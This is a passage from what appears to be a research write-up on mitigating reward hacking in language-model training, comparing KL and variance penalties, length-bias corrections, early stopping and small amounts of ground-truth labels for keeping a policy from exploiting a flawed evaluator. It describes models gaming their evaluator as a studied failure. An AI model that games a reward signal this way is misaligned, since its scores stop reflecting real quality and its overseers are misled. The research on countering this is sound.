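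Weak penalties limit the damage from false alarms, but the right strength depends on the other settings. With a KL weight of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 points cuts an answer's relative probability at the optimum to 37% of its unpenalized value. With a KL weight of 0.05, the same penalty cuts it by a factor of about 22,000. Coste and colleagues got good results by adding a weak KL penalty to an ensemble, but the weak variance penalty in Banerjee and colleagues' tests achieved almost nothing.

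A correction's effect can also scale with the size of the bias. Fein and colleagues applied their length correction to reward models whose developers had already trained out the preference for long answers. The correction changed the scores of shorter answers by less than 10%, though for one model it changed the scores of long answers by up to 20%.

Stopping early is the simplest response and captures much of the benefit. In the counseling runs, stopping at the best point without penalties would have given a score of 3.69, two-thirds of the way from the late score of 3.39 to Dynalize's 3.84. In story writing, it would have closed 60% of the gap. But finding the best point requires a trustworthy outside measure, and stopping there gives up possible improvements from longer training. Rentschler and Roberts note that early stopping avoids the collapse in accuracy but leaves the evaluator's weakness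 in place.

A small amount of ground truth worked better. When the evaluator saw the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The method isn't label-free because it needs a few known answers, which are much easier to get for school mathematics than for advice about bread.
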